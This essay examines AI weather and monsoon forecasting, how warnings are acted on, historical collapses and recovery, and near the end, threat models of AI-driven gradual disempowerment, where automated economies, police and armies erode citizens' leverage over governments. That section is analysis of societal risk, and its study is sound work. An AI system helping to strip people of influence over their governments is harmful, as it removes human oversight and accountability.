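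Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model had again outperformed the official track forecasts and all other publicly available models up to 6 September.

Before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the main American physics model kept wrongly predicting that the storm would turn out to sea. Its average five-day error for Melissa was more than 800 kilometres, according to Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025. Here's What That Means*. NOAA, the agency that includes the hurricane centre, reports that four days before landfall the official forecast was only about 20 kilometres off, and that DeepMind's model did about as well as the official forecasts or slightly better. Someone in western Jamaica who relied on the American model might have seen no need to prepare.

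AIFS gives better forecasts for far less energy, which looks like an escape from what Tainter called diminishing returns. But most of the progress in hurricane forecasting came before AIFS. Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75 percent over the past couple of decades. Weather services also still pay for satellites, weather stations and physics-based models, so AI has improved their forecasts without yet replacing much of their spending.

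### When a warning is worth acting on

One simple rule for using a forecast is to act when the probability of the event is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid.

Suppose a shopkeeper can pay 10 to move her stock upstairs, and a flood would otherwise destroy stock worth 100. Moving it costs her 10 whether or not the flood comes, while leaving it costs her, on average, 100 times the probability of a flood. The two costs are equal when that probability is 10 percent.

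| Chance of flood | Cost if she moves the stock | Average loss if she doesn't | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | Leave it |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 30% | 10 | 30 | Move it |

If moving stock costs a shop owner 10 and a flood would cause losses of 100, she should move it when the chance of a flood is 15 percent. Over 100 such warnings, she would spend 1,000 on moving stock and avoid losses of 1,500, even though 85 of the warnings would be false alarms. A town that judges its forecasters by the number of false alarms may therefore push them to warn too rarely.

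The rule counts only losses that people can still avoid. If the warning arrives when the water is already at the door, the shopkeeper may save stock worth only 20, and moving it would make sense only if the chance of flooding is above 50 percent. An extra day's notice therefore makes it worthwhile to act on less certain forecasts. The rule also leaves out the harm done by false alarms. People who have moved their stock for nothing five times may ignore the sixth warning.

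### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Indian farmers face a similar choice when the first rain falls. They could lose the crop if they sow at once and a long dry spell follows, but waiting shortens the growing season. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages with the chances that the lasting monsoon rains would soon reach their area.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) defines the start of the monsoon as the first heavy five-day wet spell that is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within the next 30 days. The forecasts gave probabilities because farmers differ in how much risk they can take. A family that lives entirely from its crop may find a 30 percent chance of a false start too risky, whereas a family with a second income may decide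 to plant. A message telling everyone to wait would have been wrong for the second family.

They also required the forecast to beat what a farmer would already know. Based on the historical record, the chance that the monsoon will begin in the week after 26 June in one region is only 9 percent, because it has usually begun by then. But a farmer knows if it hasn't, and counting only the years when the rains had not begun by that date raises the chance to 42 percent.

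More than a week ahead, the AI models alone did not pass this test. Aitken and colleagues therefore combined AIFS and a Google model with 124 years of Indian rain measurements. The combined forecast beat the farmer's likely expectations up to four weeks ahead, by about 15 percent in the first week and less after that.

In 2025, the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early, on 24 May, then stalled for more than two weeks. The combined system forecast this dry period well. Its score was about 20 percent better than that of a forecast based on historical dates, compared with 5 to 10 percent better from 2000 to 2024. The gain was larger mostly because historical dates were a poor guide to such an unusual year, while the system itself was about as accurate as usual.

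Some forecasts came too late to help farmers. The researchers divided the country into squares about 200 kilometres across, and by their definition, the monsoon had already begun in seven squares before any message went out. They left these late forecasts out of the accuracy figures. That is a fair way to measure the model's accuracy, but the figures therefore don't show how many farmers were warned too late.

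After the forecast messages went out, call centres phoned farmers in the states of Madhya Pradesh and Bihar. A minister told parliament that 31 to 52 percent had adjusted their planting decisions, mainly how they prepared the land and when they sowed, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The survey doesn't measure the forecast's effect, because farmers may give the answer that an official caller seems to want, and some would have changed their plans anyway once they saw the dry weather.

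Randomised trials of other forecasts provide stronger evidence. The Innovation Commission (2025) summarises a trial by Burlig and colleagues in about 250 Indian villages. Farmers who learned that the season would be longer than they had expected planted more land and spent 34 percent more before the harvest. Those who got bad news did the opposite. But in a trial in the state of Maharashtra, text messages with weather and market information did not change what farmers did.

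In Odisha, the charity PxD and its partners randomly chose areas whose farmers would get voice calls as well as texts. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a follow-up survey of 2,058 farmers there. Because some farmers in both groups could get texts, this design can show whether adding calls helps, but not how much the forecast itself helps.

Michael Kremer, an economist who worked on the forecasts, estimates that they probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends (PxD's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*). That is plausible because text messages are cheap. If messages cost two cents per farmer over the season, the average farmer would have to gain only about $2 for the estimate to hold. The estimate depends on how many farmers change their plans and whether they earn more by doing so.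 No one has measured either well for the 2025 programme.

### Storms stronger than any in the records

An AI model trained on past weather could fail on a storm with no precedent. In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by training an AI weather model on records with every hurricane of category 3 or above removed, then having it forecast category 5 storms, the strongest kind. It predicted the storms but greatly underestimated their strength, putting them at around category 2.

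When the researchers removed strong hurricanes in only one ocean from the training data, the model could still forecast some of them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. AI models may therefore be able to forecast a disaster that is new to one place, but not one that has never happened anywhere. Another 2025 study, by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, found that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than AI models, which tended to underestimate the records.

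DeepMind's model did well in 2025, when the Atlantic had three category 5 hurricanes, but it had learned from earlier category 5 hurricanes, so its success doesn't show how well it would forecast a storm unlike any in its training data. Its forecasts of storms' strength were also less impressive than its forecasts of their paths. They roughly matched the official strength forecasts in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific a specialised physics-based hurricane model did better four and five days ahead. AIFS also predicts a tropical cyclone's path better than its physics-based counterpart but tends to underestimate the storm's strength, perhaps partly because it uses a coarser grid.

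If the shopkeeper's forecast gives a 5 percent chance of flooding when the true chance is 20 percent, she will follow the decision rule and leave her stock where it is, losing 20 on average instead of paying 10. This could happen even if her forecasts were excellent on average over a whole year. ECMWF (2026) aims to combine AI with physics-based models rather than replace them, so a second method remains available for the storms where AI is weakest.

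### Valencia's twelve-hour delay

At about 7:30 a.m. on 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest level, for heavy rain in parts of Valencia province. The regional government did not send an emergency alert to people's phones until 8:11 p.m. By then water had filled streets, garages and ground floors in towns south of the city of Valencia. More than 220 people died in the province.

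More than 770 millimetres of rain fell in a day at Turís, inland from the city, far more than the warning had described. The regional government also says the river authority failed to warn it for two and a half hours that afternoon while water was rising in the ravine that flooded many of the towns. But it was still possible to act on the forecast, as the University of Valencia did when it cancelled its classes that day.

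Mao rejected the warning he received at Lushan, whereas officials in Valencia wasted theirs by delaying. The decision rule favours an early alert. Suppose an unnecessary alert would have cost the province €50 million in lost work, and a timely one would have avoided losses worth €2 billion, including the value placed on lives. Officials should then have sent it at any probability above 2.5 percent. A better AI forecast could have helped if they were waiting for more certainty about where the flood would strike, but not much if they did not know who should decide or were reluctant to disrupt a working day.

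The alert also told people to avoid travelling but did not tell them to go upstairs, although many victims died in garages or on ground floors. A government could deal with some of these problems without AI by writing the messages in advance and sending one automatically after a red warning unless a named official stops it. This would produce more false alarms, and the government would have to decide beforehand how many it could accept.

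### Questions without decades of records

Wars, epidemics and financial crises are harder to forecast than weather because they happen less often and in more varied ways. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI models on questions about many kinds of future events. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025, skilled human forecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. The institute's researchers projected that AI would catch up around the end of 2026, and developers have released much stronger models since those results.

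Even if AI matches the best people on such tests, a government would have less reason to trust it about a once-in-a-century crisis than about tomorrow's rain. A hurricane season produces hundreds of scored forecasts. If a model gives a major bank a 2 percent chance of collapsing next year and the bank survives, officials would learn almost nothing about whether 2 percent was right. They could score the model on smaller failures, but they would have to assume that large ones develop the same way.

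### Whether small shocks prepare people for large ones

Better warnings might also have a hidden downside if societies learn from damage. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, looked for such learning in 154 population downturns across 16 regions and 30,000 years. They estimated population from the number of radiocarbon-dated finds, then measured how far each population fell and how much of the loss it had regained by the end of the downturn.

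Populations that had more frequent downturns withstood them better and recovered more. The link was stronger for withstanding a downturn than for recovering from it. Farming and herding societies had downturns more often than most other groups, so farming may have made people more vulnerable while giving them more practice at coping. Riris and colleagues speculate that hard times led people to learn more about their land and strengthen the networks through which they shared knowledge.

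The frequency measure weakens this result. It divides each downturn's number in its region's sequence by that downturn's own length. A region's fourth downturn counts as 80 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years but only 10 if it lasts 400, even with the same earlier history. Short downturns may also be shallower because the population has less time to fall, so some of the apparent benefit of frequent shocks could come from this arithmetic rather than from learning.

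The downturns also lasted much longer than modern storms. Half lasted 98 years or more, so few people would have remembered life before one began. Any lesson had to survive in customs, such as storing more grain or keeping ties with distant neighbours. The study can't show whether a town that floods every few years copes better with a very large flood.

*Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* found a similar pattern in forests, which regrew faster where disturbances had been more frequent. It also cites research in which recovery slows as disturbance increases, a sign of lost resilience that Scheffer and colleagues also found in early farming societies. Shocks seem more likely to help when people or forests have time to recover between them.

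Forecasts also leave people with more practice at responding to floods than flood walls do. If a wall keeps out every small flood, residents may go decades without moving anything upstairs, and more people may build behind it. A family that gets a good warning still has to decide, pack and leave, so it practises those skills while losing less. People are more likely to lose the skills when automation makes the decisions too. If flood gates close and buses arrive without anyone having to act, a town's residents could forget how to evacuate without those systems and be unprepared when they fail.

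Drills can replace some of the missing experience. Before the 2011 tsunami in Japan, schools in the coastal city of Kamaishi taught pupils to run for high ground at once and not to trust official estimates of how far the water would reach. The first official warning underestimated the wave's height. Pupils from two schools near the shore reached their planned refuge, judged it unsafe and kept climbing. Nearly all of the city's roughly 3,000 schoolchildren survived.

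Drills in the same city also taught some adults to go to the wrong place. Residents of one district had practised gathering at a local disaster centre, which was convenient for older people but was not an official tsunami refuge. Many went there on the day of the tsunami, and well over 100 people died when the wave flooded it.

AI forecasting models take little computing power to run, so planners could use them to generate thousands of plausible storms for drills, and a town would not have to rehearse the same flood every year. But the worst of these storms might be too weak, so planners would also need extreme cases from physics-based models. They would also need some drills in which the warning is wrong or never arrives.

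## What the cases share and where ancient and modern breakdown differ

Kamaishi's schoolchildren survived the tsunami because they had practised running uphill. In other breakdowns too, people usually recovered faster when they already had a substitute and knew how to use it. The table compares 11 cases, including two from Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025): Cahokia, a city beside the Mississippi that had 10,000 to 15,000 people around 1050–1100, and Somalia, whose central government fell in 1991.

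| What failed | Substitute | Who still had the skill | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in Mycenaean Greece, about 1200 BC | None | Trained writers, until they died | About 400 years, with a new alphabet |
| Western Roman government, 476 | Germanic kingdoms | Roman officials, who served the new kings | Never as a single state |
| Wheel-made pottery in Britain, after about 410 | Hand-shaped pots | The last potters, for a few decades | Nearly 300 years |
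| Byzantine army pay, 7th century | Land for soldiers | Soldiers and a working central government | Nearly two centuries until the main expansion |
| Cahokia, after about 1100 | Life in other settlements | Farmers | Never as a city |
| Food supply in rural China, 1959–61 | Grain reserves, which the state held back | Farmers | About a year after the policy changed |
| Somali central government, 1991 | Local militias and traditional groups | Local leaders | About 20 years to a permanent central government |
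| Remote control of Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Hand-operated switches | Current crews | Power within six hours, normal control after more than nine weeks |
| Norsk Hydro's computers, 2019 | Paper, phones and manual work | Mostly current staff | Most production within about nine days |
| Fogbank production, 2000s | None in use | Almost nobody | About two years |
| Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | Copies in other regions, for some customers | Amazon's engineers | 14 and a half hours |

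### What made recovery quick or slow

Recovery took hours or days when current staff could do the work. The makers of Fogbank had money and a determined customer but almost no experienced workers, and recovery took them two years. Greek writers and British potters lost their customers, so they stopped training successors, and their skills were gone for centuries.

These times are not strictly comparable, because restoring power is a smaller job than rebuilding a pottery industry. The quick modern recoveries also happened in societies that were otherwise working. Ukraine's crews had fuel and open roads, and Hydro's staff could phone their customers. British potters had no such support. Ukraine's six-hour recovery is therefore a poor guide to recovery in a country that lost electricity, fuel and telephones together.

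Several of the best substitutes were leftovers, such as the Soviet-era switches in Ukraine and the binder of orders at one Hydro plant. An organisation can easily throw out such things during a modernisation without realising it has lost its fallback.

China's famine is the clearest exception to the pattern. Farmers knew how to grow food and the state had grain in store, but it took the harvest and withheld its reserves. Amazon also had expert engineers and spare equipment, yet recovery took most of a day because nobody had a procedure for that failure. Skilled people also need the authority to act and some idea of what to do first.

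In other cases, such as the Western Roman government and Byzantine army pay, nobody restored the old arrangement even though people had the skills to run it. A long recovery time can mean that people were unable to rebuild something, or that they found they could live without it.

### Most people no longer grow food

In the Guardian interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (Carrington, 2025), Kemp says a collapse today would be worse partly because most people have moved away from farming. Even at the height of the Roman Empire, he says, about 90 percent of its people were farmers in the countryside, while more than half of humanity now lives in cities. People could once go back to farming or hunting, but most now do specialised jobs and depend on global infrastructure.

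Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what would happen to harvests if a disaster disabled electricity grids around the world. They studied wheat, rice, maize and soybeans, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat. Place by place, they compared current yields with the use of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They could then lower these inputs in the model. For example, they set pesticides to zero to see how far yields would drop, as one of the researchers explains in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?*

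In the first year, farmers could ration their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and yields would fall by 15 to 37 percent depending on the crop. Once those stocks ran out, the loss would be 35 to 48 percent. Parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia could lose up to 75 percent, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

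The real losses could be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked the data to include improved seed varieties, and they think this makes their estimate too low. Their method also relies on places where farmers already work without machines and know how. A German farmer who had just lost her tractor would need trained oxen, a suitable plough and someone to teach her, and she could hardly get all three before the next sowing.

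On the other hand, people could eat much of the maize and soybeans that now go to animals. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes of grain, of which people eat 50, animals eat 40 and fuel producers use 10. A 45 percent loss would leave 55 tonnes, enough for the people if animals and fuel producers got very little. The harder problem might be moving the grain to the cities without normal supplies of fuel and electricity.

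Losing AI would not by itself stop tractors or fertiliser factories. The study covers solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions, coordinated cyber-attacks and a pandemic so deadly that people stay away from work. AI would add to the danger if attackers used it against many power grids at once, or if grid operators and factories could no longer work without it. In those cases, a modern society would be more exposed than an ancient one.

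Modern civilization is safer from ordinary crop failures than an isolated ancient kingdom was, because countries can usually buy food from somewhere with a better harvest. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) calculates that food production falls by more than 5 percent across a continent every 1.8 years on average, but falls that much globally only about once in 63 years.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers the opposite disaster, in which all farming stops but factories are undamaged. The United States would fare better than most large countries because it stores a lot of food relative to its population. Those stores would give its varied industries time to produce alternative foods, such as protein that microbes make from natural gas. The scenario is deliberately unrealistic, but it suggests that a rich country with working industry would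 still have ways to produce food after losing its farms, whereas the loss of industry would soon destroy much of the harvest too.

### Knowledge has many copies, but computers wear out

Nobody could read Linear B after its last trained writers died. Today, thousands of libraries may hold the same engineering textbook, and a small open AI model can answer questions about it offline on a good laptop. Benedict Biscop had to fetch masons from Gaul, but a village with solar panels could ask the model how to make lime mortar.

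The model would sometimes be wrong, and it could not supply knowledge that nobody had written down, such as the role of Fogbank's impurity. Builders could test the model's mortar recipe on a small wall, but a nurse could not safely test a drug dose that way.

A laptop would be very hard to replace. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (Girard, Rio and Couillet, 2025) reports that digital devices contain up to 50 chemical elements. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that can etch the most advanced chips, and each machine costs several hundred million dollars. The leading manufacturer of those chips is in Taiwan. The researchers want a smaller digital sector, so they have reason to stress its burdens, but this supply chain does depend on very few companies.

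People use most devices for only a few years, but many still work when their owners replace them. One American government system that helps run dams uses 23-year-old hardware. If a region had 100,000 laptops, could not get any more, and lost a tenth of those remaining each year, it would have about 35,000 after ten years, 12,000 after 20 and 4,000 after 30. Repairers could slow the decline by combining parts from broken machines.

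Stored knowledge could therefore last for decades, but people would have to use that time to print instructions and train one another. Old laptops might let them put off learning until it was too late, as scrap iron may have let people in post-Roman Britain put off learning to smelt.

It is also hard to practise living without computers before a breakdown. Girard and colleagues describe "ratchet effects", in which a society organises itself around a technology until individuals can no longer easily give it up. For example, a patient cannot choose paper records if her hospital no longer keeps any. Even so, a society with many copies of its knowledge is safer in this respect than Mycenaean Greece was, at least for about one working lifetime.

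### Failures travel faster, and so does help

The Western Roman Empire took most of a century to break up. A potter who noticed he was losing customers had time to take up farming. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes, so only measures already in place could limit the damage.

Help can come quickly too. Within hours of its blackout, Spain was using electricity from France and Morocco to restart its grid. But this depended on France and Morocco still having power to send.

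Suppose ten regions each have 50 repair crews, and a major failure would take 150 crews one day to fix. If one region fails, the other nine can supply the missing 100 crews by sending 11 or 12 each. If all ten fail together, each has only its own 50 crews and needs three days.

Waiting for spare parts could delay repairs much longer. Moersdorf and colleagues report that large power transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to build. A company that loses one may be able to wait for a replacement, but if hundreds of companies order at once, some could wait years.

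Faster connections make a modern society safer when only part of it fails, but they leave it more exposed to a shared weakness that brings everything down together. AI could help engineers find a fault sooner, but widespread use of the same few models would make failures more likely to coincide. Kemp also told Carrington that elites trying to regain power could now fight with nuclear weapons instead of swords, a danger that does not depend on AI.

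### Rulers who might no longer need their subjects

AI agents can already carry out some office work with little supervision, and more capable ones might do much of the work that every earlier ruler needed people for. This has no close ancient parallel. A Roman aqueduct could fail, but it could not collect taxes, issue orders or replace a soldier.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that rulers' need for people has protected those people even where they had no vote. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its decisions, and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that treats its people badly enough therefore weakens itself.

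The paper describes how this protection could disappear without any AI system rebelling. Companies replace workers with AI because they would otherwise lose business to competitors that do. Taxes then come increasingly from AI profits instead of wages, so the government has less reason to pay for education or listen to workers. Automated police and armies make protest less effective. AI companies also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to reverse.

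Suppose a government raises 100 billion dollars in tax, 80 billion of it from workers and 20 billion from AI companies. A general strike threatens most of its income. If workers instead pay 20 billion and AI companies pay 80 billion, the same strike threatens only 20 billion, and the government may wait until the strikers run out of money.

The best existing comparison is with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments that depend less on taxing their citizens can ignore them more easily. But Norway has remained a strong democracy despite its oil wealth, probably partly because it was democratic before it found oil. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they can show only part of what might happen if AI did those jobs.

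People have also put pressure on rulers by leaving. Kemp told The Great Simplification that rulers had to negotiate with people who could "just walk away". Cahokia's population halved within about 50 years as people left the city. Escape was much harder for Egyptians living along the Nile with desert on either side. A review of Kemp's book in The Tyee (2025) cites the historian Edward Gibbon's observation that Romans in trouble with the authorities found it very hard to escape them.

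The Roman state trapped its subjects but still needed them. Farmers who saw little reason to fight for the Western Empire weakened it by staying at home. Almost all habitable land now belongs to some state, so leaving one means persuading another to let you in. If a government also stopped needing its people's work, they could no longer influence it by leaving or by refusing to serve.

AI could therefore make a bad government harder to bring down. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human systems eventually collapsed when they failed to meet people's basic needs. An economy run mostly by AI could keep growing while its people lost influence over it. In their worst case, people could no longer afford food or energy because AI systems outbid them for land and other resources. Such a society would not have collapsed by Tainter's definition, since it might be more complex than ever.

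Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. Just as customers can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail, people who expect AI to replace them might force a political crisis before AI can replace them. Jedlička calls such a break in society a "social singularity".

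This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but opposition might still fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try to use governments to protect their economic power, and companies to influence the same governments. Resistance would probably have the best chance early, while employers and armies still need people. It could also turn violent and cause some of the damage it was meant to prevent.

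Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment if people can still replace the system and change the arrangement. For example, a tax office that lets AI assess every return could take the work back if it kept enough trained assessors and the legal right to overrule the system. An army without human soldiers would be much harder to change, because the government's opponents would have nobody inside it to persuade.

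### The historians' objections

Many historians and archaeologists prefer to speak of "transformation" rather than collapse because so much usually survives. Kemp notes that around 10 million people still speak Quechua, the language of the Inca Empire. Scholars still dispute how the Classic Maya period ended, about 900 to 1000. Some point to drought, poorer soil and a falling population, while others say that only a class of warring divine kings disappeared.

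In UBC alumni magazine's *What is societal collapse?*, Daniel Steel, Amanda Giang and Kian Mintz-Woo instead define a collapsed society as one that has lost the ability to meet most people's basic needs, such as food, water and security, and cannot easily regain it. The end of a colonial empire might not count as collapse under this definition, even though it removes a large system of government. Kulveit's worst case probably would, despite the growing economy.

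This definition is hard to apply to ancient societies because an empty city may mean that people died or that they moved. Kemp, in *The rewards of ruin*, notes that Syria's civil war displaced about 20 times as many people as it killed. He suspects that, for this reason, archaeologists often overestimate ancient deaths.

Some historians still argue that Rome really fell. ACOUP's *Rome* (2022), part of a series on a history blog, accepts that the Church thrived and that much continued in the East, but argues that the old urban culture collapsed. It treats economic and population evidence as decisive because most Romans were neither rich nor powerful and left no writings. One example of such evidence is the disappearance of good pottery from poor households in Britain.

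A second objection is that many people gained from collapse. Kemp reports that Mycenaean kings were about six centimetres taller than their peasants, and that men's heights rose across the eastern Mediterranean after the Bronze Age empires fell. After Egypt's Old Kingdom ended, ordinary people had richer graves. The texts that describe this period as a catastrophe came from a governor who wanted to look like a saviour and from scribes who worked for later kings.

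Kemp's main modern example is Somalia. A decade after the dictatorship fell, he reports, deaths in childbirth were down 30 percent and infant mortality was down 24 percent, but school enrolment and adult literacy had worsened. Comparing the years before and after can also leave out what happened in between, including a famine in the early 1990s that killed perhaps 200,000 people or more.

Kemp expects a future collapse to be harsher than past ones. Under his "Somalia-Denmark rule", the more a state helps its citizens and the more they rely on it, the worse its collapse will be. A collapse in a country like Denmark could be even worse if hospitals and benefit offices depended on AI and had no manual fallback.

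The choice of cases is another problem. Kemp criticises Jared Diamond's *Collapse* for relying on five historical cases, four of them small, isolated communities. Kemp's own book draws on more than 300 states, most of which did not end in societal collapse.

Studying only failures can make a common feature look like a cause. Suppose 40 of 50 kingdoms have large bureaucracies, and ten kingdoms collapse, including eight with large bureaucracies. A historian who studies only those ten may well blame bureaucracy. But the collapse rate is one in five both for kingdoms with large bureaucracies (eight of 40) and for those without them (two of ten).

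The modern cases may have the opposite bias. Norsk Hydro is famous partly because it recovered and spoke openly about the attack. A small firm that went bankrupt after a similar attack might have left hardly any account of it.

Finally, farming empires may be too different from industrial societies for their collapses to be a useful guide. Kemp replies that the modern world is an intensified version of the old one, with more hierarchy, bigger cities and far greater energy use. He estimates that an average European now uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day, compared with 4,000 for an ice-age hunter-gatherer. But a society with that much energy also has more means of repairing damage, so this comparison does not show whether it is more likely to collapse.

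### Analogies of outcome and analogies of mechanism

The objections seriously weaken an analogy of outcome, such as the claim that Rome relied on a complex administration and fell, so a society that relies on AI will fall too. That argument works only if Rome was typical of complex societies and similar to modern ones in the ways that matter. The record of past states supports neither assumption.

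An analogy of mechanism is a weaker claim, for example that a skill can disappear soon after its only employer does. The end of Linear B is good evidence for this. The loss of writing may have mattered less to farmers if they ate better afterwards, but Greeks on the mainland did lose it, whether historians call the end of the palaces a collapse or a transformation.

The cases can help explain how a mechanism works, but there are too few to show how often it operates. Historians can learn more by also studying societies that avoided the loss, such as Cyprus, where people kept writing.

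Even if the evidence strongly supports a mechanism in an ancient collapse, that mechanism may be absent today, or something else may counteract it. A hospital worried that AI is preventing its trainees from learning could turn the software off for a week and compare their work with that of doctors who trained without it. Whatever happened to the writers at Pylos, the hospital would have little reason to worry about that skill if its trainees did just as well.
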